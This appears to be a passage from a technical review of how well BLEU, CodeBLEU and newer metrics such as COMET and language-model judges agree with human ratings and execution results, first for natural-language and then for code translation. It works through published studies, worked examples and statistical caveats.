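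In the reference translation of one sentence, for example, Iran had announced that its minister Kharazi "would boycott the conference". The system in second place on BLEU omitted the boycott and referred to Kharazi's "statements to the conference". Its output matched 27 single tokens, and the two judges gave it 3 and 2 for adequacy. In the entry that people preferred, Kharazi "will not attend". That version matched only 24 single tokens but got 5 and 4 for adequacy.

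Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted seven entries and calculated *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight-line relationship with BLEU accounts for. *R*² was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency with the misjudged entry, and 0.87 and 0.742 without it.

However, English speakers had produced this entry by choosing among automatic translations of each phrase and editing the result, without working from the Arabic. The other six entries were all automatic, used the same statistical method and were trained on the same collection of translated text. This case is therefore weak evidence that BLEU misranks automatic systems. It is better evidence that BLEU can miss a large improvement in meaning, since the human editing presumably made the entry so much better.

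The second case involved only automatic systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, which used hand-written rules, with two statistical systems for translating French into English. They trained one statistical system on the full Europarl collection of European Parliament proceedings, and the other on a sixty-fourth of it, a fraction chosen to put that system's BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score suggested.

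A likely reason is that the references also came from Europarl. The statistical systems, unlike Systran, had learned the wording of parliamentary translations. If so, BLEU partly measured how closely a system's output matched Europarl's style.

### The case for keeping BLEU

Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system, comparing systems that use similar methods, and tuning a system's settings. They advised against using it to compare very different kinds of systems, or to look for improvements that are rare in the test set or that BLEU doesn't model well.

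This defence is reasonable because similar systems tend to choose similar words, so an unfair penalty for a synonym falls on all of them and mostly cancels out when they are compared. The *R*² of 0.87 among the six similar NIST entries is consistent with this. The shuffled sentences don't matter if no system being compared shuffles its output.

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter tested the defence against much more evidence. He compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as judging an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood instead of by how long patients live. A surrogate is useful only if studies show that it predicts the real outcome. Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He used thresholds from a German medical institute to class correlations of at least 0.85 as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium,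 and anything lower as low or negative.

For machine translation, most of the system-level correlations were medium or high, but the item-level ones were poor. For programs that generate text from other kinds of input, both kinds were poor. Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU to reject bad ideas, but that nobody should use it to judge individual texts or as the main evidence that a new method works.

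Even at system level, the correlations varied widely from year to year. Reiter listed ten years of results from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), all for news translated between English and German. For German to English, the correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. The negative figure means that BLEU tended to be higher for systems that people rated lower. Reiter couldn't tell whether BLEU was biased towards particular technologies, because many papers didn't describe how their systems worked.

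There was also very little evidence on whether BLEU predicts how useful a text is in practice. Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task using the text, and all its correlations were low or negative.

### Outliers and small gains

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggested that one reason for the weak early results was that strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores, as Systran did, were still taking part. By 2016 few such systems remained, and people mostly preferred the statistical ones.

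Mathur and colleagues also showed that some of the strong results were misleading. A system that is much worse than all the others is easy for any metric to put last, and that one easy decision can produce a high correlation. To find such outliers, they calculated

*z* = (*s* − median) ÷ (1.483 × median distance from the median)

for each system's human rating *s*, and removed systems with *z* above 2.5 or below −2.5. They used medians because a terrible system would distort the mean and standard deviation and might hide itself.

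A few outlying systems can distort BLEU's correlation with human ratings. For the 22 English-to-German systems at WMT 2019, the correlation was 0.97, but removing two outliers lowered it to 0.81. It also fell for English to Kazakh, from 0.85 to 0.58. For Gujarati to English, removing an outlier raised it from 0.83 to 0.97. Outliers may also have inflated the 0.99 that Papineni and colleagues originally reported, since it was based on only two human translators and three much weaker machine translation systems.

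Researchers usually want to know which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. When the BLEU difference was not statistically significant, human ratings favoured one system in half of the pairs. When the difference was significant but less than 3 points out of 100, more than half of the pairs showed no significant difference in human ratings. Between 3 and 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most published papers reported gains of 1 or 2 points, and gains of that size corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time.

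Mathur and colleagues found the same pattern of errors when they looked only at neural systems submitted by researchers, although these may still have differed a good deal from one another. This weakens the case for BLEU where it should be strongest, in comparing similar systems. BLEU may be able to track broad progress among such systems, but a typical published gain is too small to count as broad progress. Mathur and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using BLEU, switch to newer metrics, and support small gains with human evaluation.

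Researchers had been slow to take such advice. Marie, Fujita and Rubino reviewed 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and identified reliance on BLEU over all other automatic metrics as one of the field's main problems, Slator reported.

### Newer metrics, with and without references

Some newer metrics still count overlap. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so a different form of the same word gets partial credit, and spBLEU applies BLEU to fragments of words. COMET instead uses a neural network trained on human ratings to score a candidate translation, given the original sentence and a reference.

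Quality estimation doesn't need a reference translation. A model takes only the original sentence and the candidate translation as input, and predicts how people would rate the candidate. COMETKiwi does this with a network trained on human ratings. An evaluator can also prompt a general-purpose language model to give a score. Both methods avoid the problem of a poor or missing reference, but their scores are predictions and can be wrong.

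WMT merged its competitions for metrics and quality estimation in 2025 and kept them together in 2026 (WMT, 2026), so it now compares both kinds of score with the same human ratings. The 2025 figures below cover 14 language pairs and come from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 figures cover eight pairs and come from *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a translation model that reproduces results from the 2026 competition.

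| Score | Uses a reference? | Systems, 2025 | Single translations, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Single translations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
| spBLEU | Yes | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
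| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

The system-level columns measure how closely a metric and the human ratings agree on which of two systems is better, and on how certain that is. In the item-level columns, which cover single translations, the 2025 figure measures how accurately a metric ranks translations of the same passage, allowing for ties. The 2026 figure measures how well differences in score between such translations correlate with differences in human rating. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced this second statistic. The two item-level columns are therefore not comparable.

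The 2025 results surprised the organisers. BLEU beat COMET22 on both systems and single translations, and the language models that ranked systems best ranked single translations poorly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 on single translations, slightly below the 0.494 of a control model that saw neither the original text nor a reference. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the results, but noted that the passages were longer and harder than in earlier years and the languages more varied.

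Lavie and colleagues found one reason for COMET's weak showing. Developers had trained some translation systems to score well on automatic metrics such as COMET, which can raise the score more than it improves the translation. When the researchers left out systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU's 0.769. They advised developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

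In 2026 the best language models beat spBLEU on both measures without seeing a reference. Their lead was modest for ranking systems (0.92 against 0.885) but large for judging single translations (about 0.74 against 0.57). Word overlap is still a fair way to rank systems but a poor way to judge one sentence, roughly as Papineni and colleagues described in 2002. COMETKiwi22, which also uses no reference, scored well below spBLEU on both measures.

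Overlap metrics also depend heavily on good references. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of languages. In the first, judges rated the human reference above every machine translation, while in the second it ranked around the middle. BLEU's system-level agreement with people was 0.151 lower in the second group. For several language models that used no reference, agreement was higher in that group, by up to 0.201.

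Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could detect disastrous translations, meaning those that people had rated below 10 out of 100. For English to Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong script, they chose the best possible cut-off for each metric and calculated F1, which falls when a metric misses bad translations or flags good ones. BLEU scored 18%, GPT-4.1 74% and a second human annotator 86%. A metric whose average score is good enough to rank systems can still be nearly useless for detecting individual failures.

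In 2025, Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems' BLEU scores need to differ by 3.0 points before there is an 80% chance that human ratings would show a significant difference in the same direction. A gap of 0.87 points is enough for an 80% chance that the BLEU difference itself is statistically significant. A gain of 1 or 2 points can therefore easily pass a significance test even if people would not notice the improvement.

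All these comparisons treat human ratings as the correct answer, but raters disagree a great deal. In Tencent's *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points. On which of two translations was better, a single annotator agreed with the experts' revised average only 54.7% of the time.

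## Which of these faults carry over to programs

Some of BLEU's faults get worse when the text is a program, and some become easier to work around. This Java function, which adds a fee to a total and then multiplies by a rate, can serve as a reference translation for the first two comparisons:

```java
static int due(int total, int fee, int rate) {
    total = total + fee;
    total = total * rate;
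    return total;
}
```

It has 30 tokens, and `due(100, 10, 2)` returns 220.

### Order

Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that the pieces of a sentence can change places without lowering its BLEU score. Evtikhiev and colleagues note in *Out of the BLEU* that swapping two groups of words often has little effect on a sentence's meaning, while a similar swap often makes a program invalid. Wrong order is therefore more harmful in code but easier to detect, because a compiler rejects most scrambled programs whatever their BLEU score.

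Swapped statements are more of a problem, since swapping them often breaks no rule of the language. Suppose a candidate swaps the two assignments in `due`. It compiles, but `due(100, 10, 2)` now returns 210. All 30 single tokens and all 29 pairs still match, because both statements begin with `total` and end with a semicolon. 26 of the 28 triples and 23 of the 27 runs of four also match, so BLEU is ⁴√(26/28 × 23/27) = 0.943. CodeBLEU's syntax-tree score is perfect, because the two statements have the same tree shape once the leaves are removed.

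### Different code with the same meaning

Another candidate keeps the statements in order and behaves exactly like the reference, but calls the variable `sum` instead of `total`. The name occurs six times, so the precisions fall to 24/30, 17/29, 12/28 and 8/27. BLEU falls to 0.494, a drop about nine times as large as the one from the harmful change.

A synonym usually occurs once in a sentence, but a variable's name appears wherever the program uses it. Scattered changes can also lower BLEU more than adjacent ones. If *r* tokens change in separate places, they can break up to *r* × *n* runs of length *n*, but *r* neighbouring tokens break only *r* + *n* − 1. For six tokens and runs of four, scattered changes break up to 24 runs and neighbouring changes break 9.

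*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes two cases in bug repair where CodeBLEU rated GPT-4.1's edits as smaller than those of OpenAI's o4-mini, even though GPT-4.1 rewrote entire statements. It did so because GPT-4.1 left long runs of tokens unchanged around the rewrites, while o4-mini changed few tokens but renamed nearby variables.

CodeBLEU's tree and data-flow parts reduce the penalty for renaming. Ren and colleagues scored a correct candidate that differed from its reference only in one local variable's name. BLEU was 75.71 out of 100 (a figure caption in the same paper gives 68.14), but the tree and data-flow parts both scored 100, which raised CodeBLEU to 88.04.

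Evtikhiev and colleagues suggest a remedy that machine translation lacks, which is to rename all the variables in both programs by order of appearance before scoring. That would raise the score of the renamed version of `due` to 1 and leave the version with swapped statements at 0.943. It works less well when a candidate introduces an extra variable near the top, because this changes the names given to all the later ones.

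Renaming is only one of the ways in which equivalent programs differ. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, use an older scale of six ways to disguise copied code:

1. changing comments and spacing
2. renaming
3. rearranging declarations
4. splitting or merging functions
5. replacing loops and conditions with equivalent ones
6. rewriting the decision logic

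One study tested how well five code metrics, including CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU, ranked copied Java programs above independently written ones. The metrics did best at the first level and got worse from the fourth onwards.

CodeBLEU's structural parts also have trouble with the later levels. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applied edits meant to preserve a program's meaning, and most of them kept syntax and data-flow scores above 0.9. Switching between `for` and `while` loops or inserting code that never runs produced lower scores because these edits add conditions, loops and variables.

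Harmless variation is probably less of a problem in translation than in writing code from a description. The source program already supplies names and a structure, and both the translator and the person who wrote the reference tend to keep them. The remaining harmless variation comes mainly from library calls and language-specific idioms. But a translator that writes more natural code in the target language can score lower than one that copies the original line by line.

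### One wrong token

A function with *L* tokens has *L* − *n* + 1 runs of length *n*. If one token is wrong, and at least three others stand on each side of it, it spoils exactly *n* of those runs. Assuming that no n-gram occurs twice, none of the spoiled runs can find a match elsewhere, so:

*p*ₙ = 1 − *n*/(*L* − *n* + 1)

Multiplying the four precisions cancels several terms and leaves:

BLEU = ⁴√( (*L* − 5)(*L* − 7) ÷ (*L*(*L* − 2)) )

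| Tokens | BLEU with one wrong token |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.839 |
| 50 | 0.948 |
| 100 | 0.974 |
| 500 | 0.995 |

For long functions, this is roughly 1 − 2.5/*L*. The formula doesn't depend on what the error does. Replacing `+` with `-` might make nearly every output wrong, while replacing `<` with `<=` might matter on only one input. Replacing `i < n` with `i != n` is harmless in a loop that counts up from zero to a non-negative *n* in steps of one. In a 100-token function, each of these changes gives a BLEU score of 0.974.

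Sentences have the same problem, since leaving out "not" can reverse their meaning. But they are shorter, so one wrong token lowers the score more. In a sentence of 18 tokens, like the news sentence about Orejuela, it lowers the score by 16 points out of 100, compared with fewer than 3 in a 100-token function. A reader may also guess what a sentence with one wrong word was meant to say, whereas a computer runs the wrong operator as written.

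Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, describe a Python function that checks whether a text is a palindrome by comparing its characters from both ends. Changing one `!=` to `==` barely alters the code's appearance but makes it wrong on almost every input they tried. A correct one-line version, which compares the text with its reverse, looks much less like the original.

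They also measured the effect on larger samples. They took 100 pairs of equivalent programs, each a slow and a fast solution to the same problem, and 100 pairs of solutions to different problems. For a third group, they planted small errors in the slow programs and kept only the altered versions whose output differed from the original's on every test input. They repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the scores:

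| Pair of Python programs | CodeBLEU | CrystalBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Solutions to different problems | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Original and version with a planted error | 0.97 | 0.98 |

CodeBLEU scored the broken programs about twice as high as the correct ones, and CrystalBLEU scored them about two and a half times as high. These programs aren't translations, but the result is relevant because an overlap metric always compares two programs in the target language. It is an extreme case, though, because each broken program was otherwise identical to its original, while a translator's mistakes usually come with harmless differences that also lower the score.

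Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, tested more kinds of edit. Their test set has 4,415 pairs of Python functions. In 1,860 pairs, they renamed variables, converted loops, swapped operands or inserted dead code without changing the meaning. In 850 pairs, they changed one operator or truth value. The other 1,705 pairs were unrelated functions.

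Maveli and colleagues ranked the pairs by score and calculated average precision, which is highest when all the equivalent pairs come first. BLEU got 48.46 out of 100 and CodeBLEU 50.65. A random order would get about 42. Ranking all 850 altered functions first, then all the equivalent ones, then the unrelated ones would get about 47. Other orders could produce similar figures, but the paper also reports that altered functions often scored above 0.9 and tended to score higher than equivalent ones.

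The same insensitivity affects tasks in which most of the code should stay unchanged. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a literature review, describes models that revise code in response to a reviewer's comments. The revisions are so small that a model can make the wrong one and still score well. One group of researchers reported median CodeBLEU scores above 80%.

### Shared syntax

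Unrelated English sentences share words such as "the" and "of", but unrelated programs have more in common because programming languages have few keywords and strict syntax. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) compared BLEU scores for pairs of programs that solved the same contest problem with scores for pairs that solved different problems. Scores for the same-problem pairs were on average 2.36 times as high in Java and 2.51 times as high in C++. With *CrystalBLEU*, which ignores the most common n-grams, the ratios were 5.96 for Java and 6.94 for C++.

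This fault is worse for code, but it matters less in code translation because a translator seldom produces an unrelated program. It mainly raises the lowest scores that candidates get in practice, so a BLEU score of 0.3 may show little more than that both programs are in Java.

### Running the program

BLEU stands in for human judges, since nobody can run a sentence to find out what it means. A programming language, however, defines what a program does, and anyone with a working compiler can run the program and observe the result. Dristi and Dwyer, for example, ran each program and its altered version on 1,000 inputs to confirm that the two behaved differently.

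Ren and colleagues used this fixed meaning to justify comparing data flow instead of running the code. They objected that computational accuracy needs a separate setup for each language, particular compilers and enough computing power. These difficulties are real and sometimes rule out running the code, but they aren't evidence that an overlap score measures behaviour.

### A test on Java and C#

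Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, made an early attempt to test BLEU on translated programs. They trained and tested three translators on 34,209 pairs of methods (functions that belong to a class) from nine open-source projects that developers had ported from Java to C#. lpSMT was a statistical system that translated code phrase by phrase, as if it were ordinary text. mppSMT was also statistical, but translated each syntactic unit separately and then combined the results. GNMT was Google's neural translation system.

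A developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages rated 375 randomly chosen translations from each system. The developer saw the Java original and the human-written C# and used this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Does the same as the reference and can be used as it is |
| 3 | Not quite right, but the rater would fix and reuse it |
| 2 | The rater can't decide whether to reuse it |
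| 1 | Some parts are reusable, but the rater would not fix it |
| 0 | Useless |

Tran and colleagues rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1, called them semantic scores, and calculated their Spearman correlation with BLEU. This correlation is 1 when two measures rank the translations in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It was 0.523 for mppSMT, 0.570 for lpSMT and 0.658 for GNMT. If both measures roughly followed a bell curve, the better of two translations would have the higher BLEU score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

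There were errors in both directions. In Java, a call to a parent class's constructor goes inside the method's body, but in C# it goes before the body. lpSMT put half of one such call on each side of the opening brace. The result didn't compile, but its BLEU score was 0.673.

In the other direction, mppSMT translated a method correctly but used a counting loop where the reference went through the list directly. The rater gave it full marks and BLEU gave it 0.4. Part of this loss was due to spacing, because Tran and colleagues split the code at white space, and `IsSimilar(` counted as one token in the translation but two in the reference. With every name, bracket and operator separated, the score comes to roughly 0.6. *CFCEval* (2025), a later evaluation of generated code, changed the tokeniser for the same reason, since a line without spaces could count as a single token. (The reference loop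 printed in the 2019 paper is also in Java syntax, which a C# compiler would reject.)

Tran and colleagues then repeated the 2006 shuffling argument with code. They rearranged mppSMT's translations without changing the average BLEU score, and the average semantic score fell from 0.88 to 0.62. They describe the gap as nearly two levels on the rating scale, but adjacent ratings are 0.25 apart after rescaling, so it is about one level. The shuffled code still scored surprisingly well, presumably because translations are cut only at unmatched pairs, so those that matched their references exactly stayed intact. In the example they print, the method's name has moved to the end of the code. Compiling the shuffled translations would have revealed that the system was faulty.

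### RUBY

Tran and colleagues proposed replacing BLEU with RUBY, which compares dependence graphs and falls back to syntax trees, then to tokens. A dependence graph records which statements use values computed by others, and which conditions decide whether a statement runs. A loop over a list's indices and a loop over its items can have equivalent graphs even though their text differs.

At each level, the score depends on the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one version into the other:

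- Graph similarity = 1 − graph edit distance ÷ (size of reference graph + size of candidate graph)
- Tree similarity = 1 − tree edit distance ÷ (size of reference tree + size of candidate tree)
- Text similarity = 1 − token edit distance ÷ length of the longer program

The next table gives each measure's correlation with the semantic scores and the number of translations for which Tran and colleagues could build trees and graphs.

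| | mppSMT | lpSMT | GNMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.523 | 0.570 | 0.658 |
| Text similarity | 0.549 | 0.533 | 0.692 |
| Tree similarity | 0.820 | 0.786 | 0.734 |
| Graph similarity | 0.910 | 0.823 | 0.927 |
| RUBY | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.764 |
| Trees available (of 375) | 292 | 123 | 155 |
| Graphs available (of 375) | 239 | 75 | 128 |

RUBY's average correlation was 0.775, compared with 0.583 for BLEU. RUBY also ranked the three translators in the same order as the rater, with mppSMT first and GNMT last.

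The graph comparison looks best by far, but it was available for only 39% of the translations. A tool can't build a syntax tree from code with broken syntax, and a dependence graph also needs information that a bad translation may lack, such as what a name refers to. For 49% of the translations, RUBY fell back to comparing tokens. Even when both graphs exist, computing the exact edit distance between them can take impractically long, so Tran and colleagues approximated it.

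This also makes the correlations hard to compare. BLEU's correlation covers all 375 translations from each system, including the broken ones, while graph similarity's covers only those good enough to produce a graph. Tran and colleagues don't report BLEU's correlation on the same subsets. RUBY covers every translation, so its advantage over BLEU is a fairer result, but it mixes three kinds of score. The token formula divides by the length of the longer program and the other two divide by the sum of both sizes, so a score of 0.8 can mean a different amount of change for each kind.

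### How much the 2019 study shows

One developer made all 2,250 ratings in about 45 hours, or 72 seconds each, which isn't long to read three versions of a method and notice a wrong operator. Evtikhiev and colleagues cite an estimate that judging a metric on single items takes at least 15 ratings per item. They had only four or five, so they didn't attempt it. Random mistakes by the rater would have made BLEU's correlations look lower than they were. But the rater also saw the reference and may have favoured translations that resembled it, which would have made the correlations look higher.

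The figures reported for lpSMT also suggest an error in the rating or the parsing. Only 123 of its 375 translations produced a syntax tree. If the other 252 had broken syntax, none of them deserved more than a 3, and the average semantic score could not have exceeded 0.832. Tran and colleagues report 0.879, so the rater must have given a 4 to at least 71 translations that had no syntax tree. Either the rater overlooked syntax errors or the parser failed on valid code.

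The scale is also a problem for studying semantic errors, because below 4 it measures willingness to repair the code. A translation with one wrong operator is easy to fix once someone has noticed the error, so it would probably get a 3, or 0.75 after rescaling. BLEU would also give it a high score, even though the program gives wrong answers. Because the two scores would be similar, the study could make BLEU look better at detecting semantic errors than it is.

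Ease of repair is still worth measuring. Evtikhiev and colleagues describe two attempts to remove the `None` values from a Python dictionary. One filters the dictionary but has an extra bracket, and the other just lists all the values. Both fail every test, but a programmer would much rather start from the first. An overlap score may be useful for measuring this, even if it can't show whether a program is correct.

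The translators are also out of date. Much of their output had syntax errors, which a compiler can detect without a score. Syntax errors made up only 18.25% of Fan and colleagues' 2026 sample of failed function translations. Correlations measured on the older systems partly reflect how well BLEU separates broken code from valid code, which matters less now that more translations compile.

Tran and colleagues call correlations of 0.523 and 0.570 "weak", and Evtikhiev and colleagues call the average of 0.583 "rather weak", but Dristi and Dwyer call a correlation of about 0.59, from a different experiment, "moderately strong". Reiter counted any correlation below 0.70 as low for machine translation, but he found that BLEU did poorly on single sentences too. Tran and colleagues rated no translated sentences for comparison, so their figures don't show that BLEU is worse at ranking single programs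 than single sentences.

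## How to check an overlap score against correctness

To check whether an overlap score reflects correctness, an evaluator needs a set of translations and separate evidence of which ones are correct, called the ground truth. This evidence can come from running the code, which gives a pass or fail, or from programmers' ratings. Programmers can rate even code that doesn't compile, but their ratings often mix correctness with ease of repair, as in the 2019 study by Tran and colleagues.

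The evaluator also has to choose between a system-level and an item-level comparison. A team choosing between two translators needs a system-level comparison, while a team about to deploy 10,000 translated functions needs an item-level one because it has to know which functions are wrong.

The last choice is the statistic. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare rankings. If the ground truth is pass or fail, it is often clearer to report how often a randomly chosen correct translation scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. This figure, called the area under the ROC curve, is 50% for random scores and 100% for a perfect metric. It also helps to plot the scores of correct and faulty translations separately, because no cut-off can separate the two groups if their scores overlap heavily.

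### CodeBLEU's test against human ratings

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU against human ratings when they introduced it in 2020. For translation, they used methods from four open-source projects that exist in both Java and C#. They compared three automatic systems and a set of expert human translations, calculating BLEU, CodeBLEU and exact match on 500 methods. Ten judges who knew both languages then rated the four translations of each of 50 methods from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

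| Translator | BLEU | Exact match (%) | CodeBLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based statistical system | 44.53 | 13.2 | 45.71 | 3.25 |
| Neural network (Transformer) | 54.84 | 31.75 | 61.14 | 3.771 |
| Transformer with CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code | 80.18 | 60.2 | 82.74 | 4.036 |
| Human experts | 81.14 | 63.5 | 84.75 | 4.252 |

Pearson's correlation with the judges' ratings was 0.970 for CodeBLEU, 0.968 for exact match and 0.940 for BLEU. Exact match gives no credit to a translation that differs from the reference by even one token, yet it did practically as well as CodeBLEU, which also compares syntax trees and data flow. All three scores ranked the four translators in the same order as the judges, so Spearman's correlation would be 1 for each.

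Four points are very few for a correlation. Mathur and colleagues warn that Pearson's correlation is unstable in small samples, particularly when the systems are close in quality. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* between *n* pairs of numbers into

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

For CodeBLEU's *r* = 0.970, *z* is 2.09. With four translators the standard error is 1, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 2.09 − 1.96 = 0.13 to 2.09 + 1.96 = 4.05. Converting back to *r* gives an interval from 0.13 to 0.999. For BLEU the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.999. The formula is only approximate for such a small sample, but these results are clearly too uncertain to establish that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU, or that either is good. The same uncertainty applies to the recommended weights,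 which raised the correlation for translation from 0.970 to 0.975.

Ren and colleagues also split their test set into 20 blocks and found that the CodeBLEU differences between neighbouring systems in the table were highly significant, so another sample of methods would probably give similar scores. The average length of a translation would also be stable from sample to sample, so this stability isn't evidence that the scores measure correctness.

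The judges' ratings of 200 translations would have allowed a comparison with CodeBLEU scores one translation at a time, but the published correlations use only the four averages. For translation, the original validation is therefore weak evidence that CodeBLEU ranks translators as programmers would, and it doesn't test whether CodeBLEU can find a faulty translation.

### More comparisons from a few models

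Evtikhiev and colleagues found a way around the shortage of systems in 2022. They studied code generation, where a model writes code from a description, so their results apply to translation only by analogy. Their main test set, CoNaLa, has 472 short Python tasks, and programmers rated how helpful each model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 4. These are the averages for the five models, with the ratings rescaled to 100:

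| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.37 | 30.97 | 8.74 |
| TranX | 28.58 | 33.02 | 26.69 |
| TranX with extra training data | 31.48 | 34.07 | 35.22 |
| The same, with reranking of its answers | 33.14 | 34.33 | 40.10 |
| Codex | 33.04 | 46.58 | 59.85 |

Codex and the best TranX model had about the same BLEU score, although programmers rated Codex almost 20 points higher. CodeBLEU scores reflected that difference but were nearly the same for the three TranX models, whose ratings differed by up to 13 points.

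Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and colleagues made more models, which they called "synthetic", from the existing answers. They replaced between 1% and 30% of a model's worst-rated answers with the best-rated answers to the same tasks, or its best-rated answers with the worst-rated ones. This gave them over 3,000 pairs without any new ratings. For each pair, they resampled the tasks with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated the difference in score each time. They called a difference significant if the same model scored higher in at least 95% of the samples.

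Of the pairs whose BLEU scores differed by less than 2 points, 67% showed no significant difference. For CodeBLEU the figure was 55%. Even a significant difference often disagreed with the human ratings, meaning that the raters either preferred the other model or showed no significant preference:

| Size of significant difference | BLEU disagrees with raters | CodeBLEU disagrees with raters |
|---|---|---|
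| 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% |
| 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Over 10 points | 0.6% | 0% |

Evtikhiev and colleagues advise against declaring one model better on CoNaLa unless the scores differ by at least 5 points. By their own standard of 95% agreement, this threshold is still too low for BLEU and slightly too low for CodeBLEU.

They also tested code that implements cards from the game Hearthstone, and concluded that a difference of 2 points is enough for that code. This doesn't hold for BLEU, whose results didn't match the raters' judgments in 27.3% of pairs even when the difference was at least 4 points. The right threshold therefore depends on the metric and the test set, and any of these numbers needs to be checked before it is applied to translated code. The synthetic models are mixtures of the same few models' answers, so 3,000 pairs of them contain much less information than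 3,000 pairs of independent models would.

### Checksums as the ground truth

Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, replaced human opinion with execution. They tested decompilers, which translate low-level machine code back into a higher-level language. The main one was Meta's LLM Compiler, a language model that translates x86 assembly into the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler tools. The test works like this:

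1. Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, generates a random C program. As the program runs, it combines its intermediate values into a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if any of those values changes.
2. A compiler turns the program into a binary, either without optimisation (`-O0`) or with heavy optimisation (`-O3`). Running the binary gives the reference checksum.
3. The decompiler translates the binary.
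4. A compiler turns the translation into a new binary. The translation passes if this binary runs and produces the reference checksum.

Compiler testers use the same idea to find faulty optimisations, because a program should give the same checksum at every optimisation level. Nobody has to write test cases or a reference translation, so the evaluator can generate as many programs as needed.

Näumann and colleagues generated 1,024 programs. The language model translated 33% of them correctly at `-O0` and 63% at `-O3`. Two rule-based decompilers, RetDec and McToll, translated none correctly at either level.

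The study calculated overlap scores by comparing the assembly code of each recompiled translation with the original assembly. It included only translations that compiled, 566 at `-O0` and 919 at `-O3`. It is particularly relevant to silent errors because the compiler had already caught the others. Most of the remaining failures were wrong checksums, and a few were crashes or timeouts.

The correlation between a score and a pass-or-fail result has a simple formula:

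*r* = (average score of passes − average score of failures) ÷ *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of all the scores and *p* is the share of passes. The table's last column converts *r* into the chance that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, assuming the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. BLEU-1 counts only single tokens, and BLEU-4 is the usual version.

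| Optimisation | Score | Average, passes | Average, failures | *r* | Pass scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-O0` | BLEU-1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 | 42% |
| `-O0` | BLEU-4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 | 48% |
| `-O0` | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 47% |
| `-O3` | BLEU-1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 51% |
| `-O3` | BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 61% |
| `-O3` | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 72% |

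At `-O0`, all three scores did about as well as chance at ranking a correct translation above a faulty one. CodeBLEU did better at `-O3`, but it would still rank the faulty translation higher in more than a quarter of such pairs. Näumann and colleagues also found that programs scoring above 0.9 often failed and programs scoring below 0.7 often passed.

The study doesn't test source-to-source translation, though. An evaluator of Java-to-Python translations would compare the candidate directly with a Python reference. Näumann and colleagues decompiled assembly, recompiled the result and compared the two assembly versions. Recompiling can remove some harmless differences, such as variable names, and add others, since the compiler may optimise the same calculation differently. The researchers also tested only one language model, in a single run, on random programs that may differ from its training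 data.

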